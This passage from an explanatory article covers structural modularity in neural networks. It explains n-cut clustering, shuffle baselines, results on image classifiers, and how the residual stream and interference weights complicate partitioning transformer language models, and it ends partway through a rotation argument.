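# Structural modularity in transformer language models and the problem of the residual stream

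## Background: what a structural module is and how a transformer is wired

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units, called neurons, connected by numerical weights that set how strongly one neuron's output affects another. Structural modularity is the degree to which the neurons fall into groups with strong weights within groups and weak weights between them. Researchers first tested for such groups in small networks that classify images. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to test because every layer takes its input from one shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it.

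Researchers are interested in modules mostly because they want to understand networks piece by piece. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) notes that in a modular system, an analyst can inspect the function of each module and then combine the results into an account of the whole. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) adds that modular systems are more robust, because damage to one module need not bring down the rest and critical points of failure are easier to spot. If an unwanted ability sat in one group of neurons, a developer could also delete that group and keep everything else. These benefits all depend on the modules interacting little. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) states that modules can be interpreted in isolation only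 if the interaction between them is minimal.

It also presupposes that different groups do different work, which the weights alone cannot establish. Functional modularity is the degree to which different functions or tasks rely on different parts of the network. A network can have a good deal of structural modularity and very little functional modularity. Béna and Goodman deliberately built such a network, with two modules of 25 neurons each, dense connections inside each module, and an adjustable fraction *p* of the possible connections between them. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit and had to recognise it. The right answer also depended on whether the two digits had the same parity, so in the ideal case the modules needed to exchange only one bit.

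The standard measure of structural modularity, Q, compares the connections inside modules with those of a random graph. For this layout it equals (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*), which has a maximum of 0.5. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways, for example by training a second network to read digit identity out of each module. The modules specialised only weakly even with Q above 0.4, where by the formula fewer than one in nine of the possible cross-connections are active. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. The experiment shows that structural modularity does not guarantee functional specialisation, but it used a toy network of fifty neurons and a made-up task, so it cannot show how often larger networks have one without the other.

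The reverse case exists too. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) uses a test from neuroscience called double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs task A and spares task B, and damage to another part does the opposite. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks (networks that feed their own activity back in at each time step) on eleven cognitive tasks and tested two that had nothing in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. In networks with the tanh activation function, assigning whole neurons to the two tasks and switching each set off gave a dissociation index of 0.00. An optimised assignment raised it only to 0.08. But when they first rotated the space of neural activity and then switched off directions in the rotated space, the index rose to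 0.37, and with a more general linear map it rose to 0.47.

So the two tasks relied on separable machinery, but it ran along directions that mix many neurons, so no grouping of neurons would have revealed it. One should not read too much into the size of the effect, since networks with a different activation function, softplus, reached 0.59 with whole neurons alone.

### From weights to a graph

The multilayer perceptron is the simplest network on which to test for structural modules. It consists of successive layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the result, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

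Filan and colleagues turn such a network into a weight graph. Every neuron becomes a node, including the input pixels and the output scores. Two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge, whose weight is the absolute value of the network weight between them. One of their image classifiers has 28 × 28 pixels, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs, so its graph has 1,818 nodes and just under 400,000 edges if no weight is zero. The graph omits biases and the signs of the weights, so a strongly inhibiting weight counts the same as a strongly exciting one. It also contains no information about data, so two neurons with a large weight between them count as close even if no real input ever activates both.

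A good partition of this graph is one in which little edge weight crosses from group to group. Filan and colleagues measure this with the normalized cut, or n-cut. Call the sum of all edge weights at a neuron its degree, and the sum of the degrees in a group X the volume of the group, vol(X). Write W(X, X̄) for the total weight of the edges that run from X to the rest of the network. For a partition into *k* groups,

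$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Lower values mean a more clusterable network. Dividing by volume penalizes partitions that split off a single weakly connected neuron, which would otherwise often score best. A lone neuron adds 1 to the sum, the most any group can add, because all of its edges leave the group.

The n-cut divided by *k* is the probability that a random step leaves its group. Suppose you pick one of the *k* groups at random, then a neuron in that group with probability proportional to the total weight of its edges, and then follow one of those edges with probability proportional to its weight. In a dense graph with nearly uniform weights, randomly partitioned into twelve equal groups, this step ends outside the group about eleven times in twelve, so the n-cut is near 11. Filan and colleagues divided untrained perceptrons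 into twelve groups with an algorithm that looks for the best split, and the n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4.

A network of six neurons is small enough to do by hand. Let it have two inputs (a1, a2), two hidden neurons (h1, h2) and two outputs (o1, o2). The weights a1–h1, h1–o1, a2–h2 and h2–o2 have size 4, and it does not matter which of them are negative. The other four weights have size 1. Each input and each output then has degree 4 + 1 = 5, and each hidden neuron has degree 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. Take the groups {a1, h1, o1} and {a2, h2, o2}. Both have volume 5 + 10 + 5 = 20, and the edges between them are the four small ones, with total weight 4. Hence

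$$\text{n-cut}=\frac{4}{20}+\frac{4}{20}=0.4$$

and the probability of leaving the group is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. If h1 and h2 change places, the four large edges cross the boundary instead, the n-cut becomes 16/20 + 16/20 = 1.6, and the probability of leaving rises to 0.8.

A network with hundreds of neurons has too many partitions to try them all, and finding the one with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem in three steps.

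1. Put the edge weights in a matrix A and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D. Form the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A), and compute the *k* eigenvectors that have the smallest eigenvalues.
2. Give each neuron *k* coordinates, namely its own entries in those *k* eigenvectors.
3. Run k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into *k* clusters of near neighbours, on these coordinates.

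An extreme case shows why this works. If the graph consisted of *k* pieces with no edges between them, the *k* eigenvectors would be constant on each piece, so all the neurons in a piece would land on the same point. With weak edges between the pieces, the neurons in each piece land close together instead, and the pieces stay separate. In the six-neuron network, the first eigenvector is constant and the second is +1 on a1, h1 and o1 and −1 on the others, so k-means recovers the split at once. On a large network the algorithm may miss the best partition, so the n-cut it finds is an upper bound on the lowest possible n-cut.

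A low n-cut is still weak evidence that training has organised a network into modules, because a clustering algorithm can exploit any unevenness in the weights, even if the large weights are where they are by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore compare each network with a shuffle baseline. They randomly permute the entries of each weight matrix, rebuild and recluster the graph, and record the new n-cut. Each shuffled copy has the same weights in each layer, including the same number of zeros, in a different arrangement. They make 50 copies of each perceptron, so a network whose n-cut is below those of all 50 copies has a one-sided p-value just under 0.02. The raw n-cut measures what they call absolute clusterability, and the comparison with the shuffled copies measures relative clusterability.

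The six-neuron network shows why the comparison is useful. Each of its two weight matrices contains two large and two small weights, which can be arranged in six ways, giving 36 arrangements in all. Six of these allow an n-cut of 0.4, the lowest of any arrangement. One shuffle in six therefore does as well as the original, so the network would fail this test even though it looks perfectly organised.

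Golechha and colleagues use a different measure, in part because they wanted one that they could optimise directly during training. It applies to a single weight matrix *W*. Assign each row (an input neuron of the layer) and each column (an output neuron) to one of *k* clusters. The within-cluster share C is the fraction of the squared weight that connects a row and a column of the same cluster:

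$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

A higher C means more clusterable, the opposite of the n-cut. Squaring the weights also makes large ones count for more. In the first matrix of the six-neuron network, 8 of the 10 units of absolute weight lie inside the groups, a share of 0.8, whereas C is 32/34, or about 0.94. Values of C and the n-cut cannot be converted into each other.

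For *k* equal clusters chosen without regard to the weights, C should be about 1/*k*, because the matrix has *k* within-cluster blocks that each cover 1/*k*² of its entries. This rule fails when the clusters differ in size. If one of two clusters holds 90 percent of both the rows and the columns, its block covers 81 percent of the matrix and the smaller block covers 1 percent, so C would be about 0.82 by chance. Golechha and colleagues avoid this problem in their trained models by making all clusters the same size. They usually use four, which gives a chance level of 0.25.

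### A transformer layer

A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. It first looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, which is a perceptron with one hidden layer.

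Attention moves information from one token's position to another's. An attention block contains several heads that operate in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by a matrix to produce a shorter value vector, often with 64 or 128 entries. For each position, the head then takes a weighted average of the value vectors at that position and earlier ones. The weights come from comparing the current position's vector with the vectors at those positions, so they change with the text. The head then multiplies the average by an output matrix to return it to full length. Implementations usually join the results of all heads and apply one large output matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as giving each head its own smaller matrix and adding the outputs.

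The feed-forward block handles each position separately. Let *x* be the vector that enters it. Each hidden unit, or feed-forward neuron, has an input weight vector *kᵢ*, with as many entries as *x*, and an output weight vector *vᵢ* of the same length. With *f* for the activation function, *cᵢ* for the neuron's bias and *b* for a bias on the output, the block computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i+c_i)\,v_i+b$$

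The product of *x* and *kᵢ* sets how active neuron *i* is, and the neuron contributes its output vector in proportion to that activity. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) call *kᵢ* the neuron's key and the output vector its value (a different sense of "value" from the one in attention). In the 16-layer model they studied, which was trained on Wikipedia text, one first-layer neuron was most active on passages ending in "substitutes", and one last-layer neuron was most active on passages about television shows.

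A layer usually has four times as many feed-forward neurons as *x* has entries, as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes. The model of Geva and colleagues has 4,096 neurons per layer and 1,024 entries in *x*, for a total of 65,536 neurons across all layers. If *x* has *d* entries, the two feed-forward matrices have 8*d*² weights per layer and attention has 4*d*², so about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward blocks.

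A feed-forward layer's output sums the contributions of its neurons, so their order doesn't affect it. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to rearrange a trained layer so that the neurons in each chosen group are adjacent. Any grouping splits the output exactly into one partial sum per group, plus the bias. Because every feed-forward layer can be divided this way, a grouping is a finding only if its groups have some further property, such as neurons that tend to be active together.

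Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Write *x*⁰ for the embedding of a token, and *aˡ* and *mˡ* for what the attention block and the feed-forward block of layer *l* add at that token's position. After *L* layers the stream holds

$$x^{L}=x^{0}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^{l}+m^{l}\right)$$

For instance, the attention block of layer 5 takes as input the sum of the embedding and the eight outputs of the four layers before it. The feed-forward block of layer 5 takes that sum plus the new attention output. Most transformers also rescale the vector before each block, a step called layer normalization. Researchers say that a block reads from the stream when it multiplies the stream by its input weights, and writes to the stream when it adds its result. The stream does no processing of its own. After the last layer, one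 more matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

### Experts, superposition and circuits

Some transformers have modules by design. A mixture-of-experts layer contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to work by Jacobs and others in 1991, and its first use in a large language model to Shazeer and others in 2017. The designer fixes the boundaries between experts before training, whereas researchers testing for structural modularity look for boundaries that nobody designed.

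Superposition occurs when a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Saha and colleagues distinguish this from modularity, because two features can share neurons and still belong to computations that researchers can disrupt separately. Researchers disagree about how much superposition undermines the single neuron as a unit of study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to re-express a model's activity in more interpretable units.

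A circuit is a small set of a model's components that is enough to reproduce one behaviour. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by removing it, which should damage the behaviour, and by running it alone, which should preserve it. Circuits may overlap, unlike the modules in a partition, which puts every neuron in exactly one group. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models and found that even circuits for unrelated tasks shared most of their components when those components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks.

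## Clustering the weights of small image networks

Ordinary training makes small image classifiers more clusterable than chance, but only modestly and not under every training method. Filan and colleagues showed this first for perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. They trained the networks for 20 passes through the data on two standard sets of 28 × 28 greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). Over another 20 passes, they pruned the networks by setting small weights to zero until 90 percent of the weights were zero. They pruned because pressure to limit connections is one proposed cause of modularity in biology.

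Filan and colleagues also varied the method of preventing overfitting. Dropout switches off a random half of the neurons at each training step. An L1 penalty adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the training loss, which pushes many weights to zero. An L2 penalty adds their squares, which mostly shrinks the large ones. They trained five networks per condition, split each into 12 clusters before and after pruning, and compared it with 50 shuffled copies of itself. The table gives some of their averages, including a few for the convolutional networks discussed later.

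| Network and data | Training | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| | plain, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| | dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| | L1, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| | L2, pruned | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | plain | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
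| | plain, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| | L2 | 8.05 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
| | L2, pruned | 10.75 | 9.76 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | plain, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| | dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

### Perceptrons: a reliable but small effect

All 20 perceptrons trained without an L1 or L2 penalty, on either data set, had lower n-cuts than all of their shuffled copies, both before and after pruning. But the margins are narrow. On MNIST, the n-cut is about 3 percent below the shuffle average for plain pruned networks and about 10 percent below it for pruned networks trained with dropout. The larger margin with dropout is surprising, since one might expect dropout to make each neuron spread its weight over many others.

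Pruning lowered the n-cut of the plain MNIST networks from 10.02 to 8.88, but it also lowered the average for the shuffled copies from 10.17 to 9.18. Most of the drop therefore comes from having fewer connections, wherever they are. Filan and colleagues also made copies that kept the surviving connections in place and shuffled only their weights. These copies had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones, and the trained networks had lower n-cuts again, so both the choice of connections and the sizes of the remaining weights contribute to the low n-cuts.

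In a second set of runs, the effect was very reliable but small. Filan and colleagues trained ten pruned networks per condition and compared each with 320 shuffled copies. With 7 clusters, the MNIST networks trained with dropout had an average n-cut of 4.22, against 4.71 for the shuffles, and each of the ten had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its copies. The shuffled values vary so little that the gap is about 20 standard deviations. But the probability that a random step leaves its group, which is the n-cut divided by 7, falls only from 0.67 to 0.60. These networks are among the most clusterable perceptrons in the study, yet well over half of a typical group's edge weight still leads out of the group.

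The first version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), acknowledged that the trained networks were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". A later workshop paper, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), described image classifiers as "often highly clusterable", though "reliably" would fit the figures better than "highly".

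### Where the method fails

The effect disappears with 2 clusters. None of the 40 networks in that test had a significantly low n-cut, and the averages were almost identical (0.333 for plain MNIST networks, 0.330 for their shuffles). Filan and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for any number of clusters that is not too small. A likely explanation for the exception is that the two-way division with the lowest n-cut may separate the early layers from the late ones. The edges between the two groups would then be those of one weight matrix, and shuffling within layers does not change the total weight of any matrix. A trained network and its shuffled copies would therefore have the same n-cut, however well organised the trained network is.

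The L1 and L2 penalties caused a different problem. Some networks trained with L2 had n-cuts near zero, apparently because small groups of neurons had become almost detached from the rest. Such a group adds almost nothing to the n-cut, so a partition into one large group and a few detached ones scores very well. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero, because they felt that the low values did not describe most of the network. That was sensible, but it means the L2 averages leave out some runs.

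Detached fragments may also explain the strangest row in the table, in which L1 networks have an n-cut of 10.06 and their shuffled copies 2.72. If only a few large weights remain, shuffling them can easily leave small groups cut off. The shuffled copies would then not be a neutral baseline, and the comparison would be weak evidence about the trained network.

The training data also matter. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports results for perceptrons trained on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Without dropout, only one network in ten had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles, and five in ten had a higher n-cut than all of them. With dropout, nine in ten had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles. These perceptrons classified only about 42 percent of test images correctly, so they may not be representative of networks that perform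 well.

### What produces the clusters

Gradient descent alone does not produce clusters. Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks failed to learn. Before pruning, the n-cuts stayed at about 10.3, the level of untrained networks, and after pruning they matched those of the shuffled copies. Training for 1,000 passes instead of 20 made no difference. The researchers then reduced the set to 3,000 random images and trained for longer, so that networks without dropout could memorise every label. All ten of these networks had lower n-cuts than all their shuffled copies, by about as much as networks trained on real images (8.75 against 9.15). Clusters seem to form when a network fits its training data, even if the data contain no pattern that could generalise.

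It is less clear why fitting has this effect. Filan and colleagues guessed that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently, and they designed tasks to test this. In the "halves" tasks, each image consists of two narrow pictures side by side. In one version, both pictures show the same class, and the network has to name it. In the other, the two classes are drawn independently, and the network has to give their sum modulo 10. For this version, it would help to process each half separately and combine the results at the end.

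The MNIST results matched the prediction. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below the shuffle average in the sum version and only 0.11 below it in the same-class version. On Fashion-MNIST, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35 respectively, and the n-cut itself was higher in the sum version, the opposite of the prediction.

Results on two other tasks were also mixed. Perceptrons that computed 512 polynomials of two input numbers, many of which shared terms, were clearly clusterable. Their n-cut after pruning was 8.01, against 9.30 for the shuffled networks. But when Filan and colleagues mixed MNIST with images in which the network had to count vertical lines, the n-cuts fell between those for the two separate data sets. If different regions of the network had specialised in different kinds of image, the mixture should have given the lowest n-cut of the three.

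### Convolutional networks and ResNets

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each of its channels is a map of where one pattern occurs. Filan and colleagues treated each channel as a node and weighted the edge between two channels by the sum of the absolute weights in the part of the filter that connects them. They left out the input and the final fully connected layers.

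The perceptron results mostly failed to carry over to a small network with three convolutional layers of 64 channels. On MNIST, plain training gave n-cuts no different from those of the shuffles. Pruning lowered the n-cut a little but lowered the shuffles' n-cut more, so the pruned networks were less clusterable than their own shuffled copies. Only the L2 penalty without pruning clearly helped (an n-cut of 8.05 against 10.25), and adding pruning removed the benefit. The same penalty had tended to reduce clusterability in perceptrons, and no single training method helped in both kinds of network.

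VGG, a much deeper convolutional design, was clearly more clusterable than its shuffles only when trained with dropout and then pruned. On CIFAR-10, these networks had an n-cut of 6.34, about 20 percent lower than the 7.98 of their shuffles. Adding an L2 penalty gave a similar result in four of five runs. Without dropout or without pruning, VGG networks were almost never more clusterable than their shuffles. Filan and colleagues point out that dropout is standard for VGG but pruning is not.

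They then took six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and compared each with 100 shuffles.

| ImageNet network | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 1% |

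All six passed, with p-values of 0.01 or, for Inception-V3, 0.02. Nobody had pruned these networks or chosen their training to suit the test, so they are the best evidence that clusterability is common. The last three rows also show why raw n-cuts should not be compared across designs. Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut, but its shuffled copies have n-cuts nearly as low, so almost all of its clusterability comes from the layout its designers chose. Depth can also lower the n-cut, because a deep network has many places between layers where a cut gives a low n-cut.

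The three ResNets resemble transformers in that they contain skip connections, through which a block of layers adds its output to its own input, much as a transformer block adds to the residual stream. Filan and colleagues define edges only between channels in adjacent layers and give no separate rule for skip connections. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by largely the same researchers, gives the rule in a footnote, which says that a unit feeding several layers through skip connections counts as separate neurons. Filan's dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), combines the two studies but repeats the footnote only for the follow-up. The original ResNet figures probably rest on the same rule, but neither the follow-up nor the dissertation confirms it.

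Under this rule, a channel that feeds two layers, B and C, becomes two nodes in the graph, one with edges to B and the other with edges to C. The two nodes carry the same signal, but no weight connects them, so a partition can put them in different groups without cutting an edge between them. A plain skip connection has no edge either, because it adds numbers without multiplying them by a weight. The graph therefore leaves out the running sum that later layers share. The shuffled copies leave it out too, so the comparison with them is fair in that respect. But if the ResNets were converted to graphs this way, their low n-cuts are not evidence that a network built around a shared sum can split into modules.

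### Whether the clusters do anything

A low n-cut does not guarantee that the clusters have different functions, so Hod and colleagues looked for two signs of function, importance and coherence. A group of neurons is important if removing it lowers the network's accuracy, and coherent if its neurons respond to related features of the input.

They divided each network into 16 clusters, or 32 for ImageNet networks, and split every cluster by layer. They compared each resulting group with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. To test importance, they set all weights into and out of the group to zero and measured the drop in accuracy. Their main test of coherence was to construct an image that excites the whole group as strongly as possible and measure the group's response. If one image can excite all the neurons at once, the neurons probably detect related things.

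Hod and colleagues summarise the comparisons in two ways. The Fisher statistic is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the group's rank among the random sets, scaled to run from 0.025 (ahead of all 19) to 0.975 (behind all 19). Chance gives 0.98, and higher values mean that unusually many groups rank near the top. The effect measure is the average of 2*x*/(*x* + *μ*), where *x* is the group's score and *μ* the mean score of its random sets. It equals 1 when the groups do no better than random ones. These are the results for clusters computed from the weights of the whole network:

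| Network | Importance: Fisher | Importance: effect | Coherence: Fisher | Coherence: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not tested | not tested | 1.91 | 1.06 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | not tested | not tested |

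Every Fisher statistic here is significantly above chance except the 1.10 for coherence in the small convolutional network. Yet in three of the five networks tested for importance, the average group mattered less than a random one. Both can be true because the logarithm gives most weight to the top ranks. A group that ranks above all its random sets contributes 3.7 to the average, and a group that ranks below all of them contributes 0.03. If the groups were split evenly between these extremes, the statistic would be about 1.9. So clustering finds some groups that matter a great deal and many that hardly matter.

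Coherence is weak in the ImageNet networks, where an effect of 1.04 to 1.06 means that the best image excites a cluster only about 10 percent more than it would a random group. Hod and colleagues also tested whether clusters specialise in particular classes, by checking whether removing one reduced performance on some classes much more than on others. Only the CIFAR-10 network scored above chance, and VGG-16 scored well below it (0.49). They also built clusters from correlated activity instead of weights. Neither method was clearly better overall, although the activity-based clusters were far more coherent on CIFAR-10 (2.34 against 1.46).

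The most intuitive example comes from the halves task, which Hod and colleagues built to encourage a modular solution. They visualised clusters in the first layer of perceptrons that had learned to add the two digits, and almost every cluster responded mainly to one side of the image, as expected of a modular solution.

One worry is that neurons that duplicate each other would tend to land in the same cluster and look coherent without performing any distinct sub-task. Hod and colleagues reply that networks trained without dropout or L2, which should contain fewer duplicates, still show importance and coherence. This reply is hard to assess because their tables for the two kinds of test give identical figures for those networks, probably through a copying error. Their stronger reply is that clustering by correlated activity, which should pick up duplicates more readily than clustering by weights,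 did not reliably find more important or more coherent groups.

Apart from the polynomial exercise, every network in these studies classifies images. Filan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their work and leave open whether networks in other domains are clusterable.

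## Why the residual stream complicates the partition

A transformer language model must be turned into a graph before it can be clustered, and there is no obvious way to do this. Every weight between hidden layers in a perceptron connects two neurons, but no weight in a transformer connects feed-forward neurons in different layers. Instead, the earlier neuron's output weights lead into the residual stream and the later neuron's input weights lead out of it, with attention blocks using the same stream in between. A researcher can make each stream coordinate (one entry of the residual stream vector) a node, or multiply the output and input weights together so that neurons connect directly, but the two choices cause different problems.

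### Every layer connects to every later one

Take a neuron *i* in one feed-forward layer, with activity *sᵢ*, and a neuron *j* in any later one. Since blocks only ever add to the stream, the term *sᵢvᵢ* that neuron *i* wrote is still part of the sum when neuron *j* multiplies the stream by its input vector *kⱼ*. Leaving normalization aside for the moment, the term contributes

$$k_j\cdot(s_i v_i)=s_i\,(k_j\cdot v_i)$$

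*kⱼ · vᵢ* therefore acts as a weight from neuron *i* to neuron *j*, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight. The matrix of all virtual weights between two layers is the later layer's input matrix, whose rows are the vectors *kⱼ*, times the earlier layer's output matrix, whose columns are the vectors *vᵢ*.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often use for such work, has 12 layers, each with 3,072 feed-forward neurons, and a residual stream with 768 coordinates. Its layers form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and each pair has a virtual weight matrix of 3,072 by 3,072. That makes about 623 million virtual weights, compared with about 57 million actual weights in the feed-forward layers. Of the 66 pairs, 55 skip at least one layer. Attention heads add more edges because, as Li and Subramani point out, any component's output can influence any later component.

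The 623 million virtual weights cannot vary freely. Each matrix is a product with an inner dimension of 768, so its rank (the number of independent directions it can carry) is at most 768, although a matrix of its size could have rank 3,072. The shuffle baseline permutes the virtual weights at random, which would almost certainly produce full-rank matrices that no transformer with a 768-entry stream could have. A fairer baseline would shuffle the input and output matrices before multiplying them.

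The extra edges also change what a given n-cut means, because a deep perceptron, unlike a transformer, can get a low n-cut from its depth alone. Suppose all weights are equal. Cutting a perceptron with 12 equally wide layers through the middle severs one of its 11 weight matrices and gives an n-cut of only 0.18. The same cut in the virtual weight graph of a 12-layer transformer severs 36 of the 66 matrices and gives an n-cut of 1.09, slightly worse than a random split.

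Dense connections through the residual stream don't rule out modules. Adjacent layers of a perceptron are fully connected too, and clustering still works on perceptrons because it uses the sizes of the weights. A module could consist of neurons in layers 2, 5 and 9 if the virtual weights among them were large. Density makes the computation bigger and raw n-cuts hard to compare, but whether the large weights are concentrated in groups is still an empirical question.

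A large virtual weight between two layers does not guarantee that the earlier one influences the later one, because a layer in between may remove the signal. Elhage and colleagues found feed-forward neurons whose output vectors point roughly opposite to their input vectors, and suggest that these neurons may delete information that earlier layers wrote, to free space in the stream.

### Many of the connections may be accidental

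A transformer has many more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through GPT-2 small, 18,432 neurons have written to the stream and another 18,432 have yet to read from it. The stream has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 vectors in it can be mutually perpendicular, and most of the neurons' vectors must overlap a little. Every overlap between an output vector and a later input vector is a nonzero virtual weight, whether or not it is useful to the model.

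A rough calculation shows how much these overlaps could matter. Suppose all the input and output vectors in GPT-2 small had length 1 and pointed in random directions. The average virtual weight would then have an absolute size of about 0.029. Each neuron has 11 × 3,072 = 33,792 virtual weights, so their absolute sizes would add up to about 970. If the neuron also had ten useful connections of size 1, they would make up only about 1 percent of its edge weight and have little effect on the n-cut. If the weights were squared, the accidental ones would add up to 44 and the useful ones would make up about 18 percent of the total, so a measure like the within-cluster share C should be less affected by the overlaps than the n-cut. Real neurons don't point in random directions, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem.

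Researchers at Anthropic call the accidental connections interference weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider two ways to define them. One compares the trained network's weights with the ideal weights of a larger network that has room for every feature. Under the other, a weight counts as interference if removing it does not increase the loss.

In their more realistic toy model, Olah and colleagues trained a network to imitate a circuit of 128 features through a layer of only 16 dimensions. The circuit consisted of 8 separate blocks, so it was perfectly modular. But in the trained network, real weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so deleting the small weights would not have recovered the circuit. The researchers describe the work as very preliminary and had to search for a set-up that produced the overlap.

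A year later, *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model* (2026) gave the first demonstration in a trained language model, a one-layer transformer with 256 stream coordinates, no normalization and 2.9 million parameters. Turner, Wu and Batson replaced its feed-forward neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, an auxiliary network that learns to reproduce a layer's output using more interpretable units. They then multiplied out every path between input tokens, positions, features and output scores, which turned the model's parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

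They measured two properties of these weights. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for a harmful weight. One of their examples is the token "IN", which occurs in capitalised words such as ACETYLCHOLINE. Its largest virtual weight to any output raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, but competing paths usually outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the token's most effective weights.

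Across the whole model, removing the least effective virtual weights raised the loss much less than removing the smallest ones, although for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were also very helpful. Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70 percent of the weights and raise the loss by only about 0.01 nats. Removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1 nats. The loss at the end of training was about 3.33 nats.

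The remaining weights were still dense. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent lowered the loss on average, though an estimated 2.4 percent of weights provided 90 percent of the benefit. When the researchers kept only the most effective 1 percent, about as many weights as the original model has, performance suffered badly. They suspect that the density comes from using tokens and features as units, and that other units would give a sparser picture.

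A one-layer model has no virtual weights between feed-forward layers, so we cannot use these figures to estimate what share of GPT-2's 623 million virtual weights is interference. They do show that the size of a virtual weight is an unreliable sign of its importance, and both the n-cut and C use only size. The problem may also exist in larger models, since Anthropic researchers had already found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

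The shuffle baseline gives some protection, because a network with real modules should still have a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies if they contain as much accidental overlap as the original. The gap could be very small, though, and a network could be well organised in the weights that matter while its full graph looked almost uniform.

### The axes of the stream are partly arbitrary

Treating the stream coordinates as nodes avoids both problems, since each edge is then one of the model's own weights. For all of GPT-2 small's feed-forward layers, such a graph would have 57 million edges instead of 623 million. But a transformer can compute the same function with entirely different coordinates.

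To see why, rotate the stream by a matrix *R*, so that every stream vector *x* becomes *Rx*. Rotate every input and output vector in the same way, so that *kᵢ* becomes *Rkᵢ* and *vᵢ* becomes *Rvᵢ*. A rotation does not change the product of two vectors, so

$$(Rk_i)\cdot(Rx)=k_i\cdot x$$

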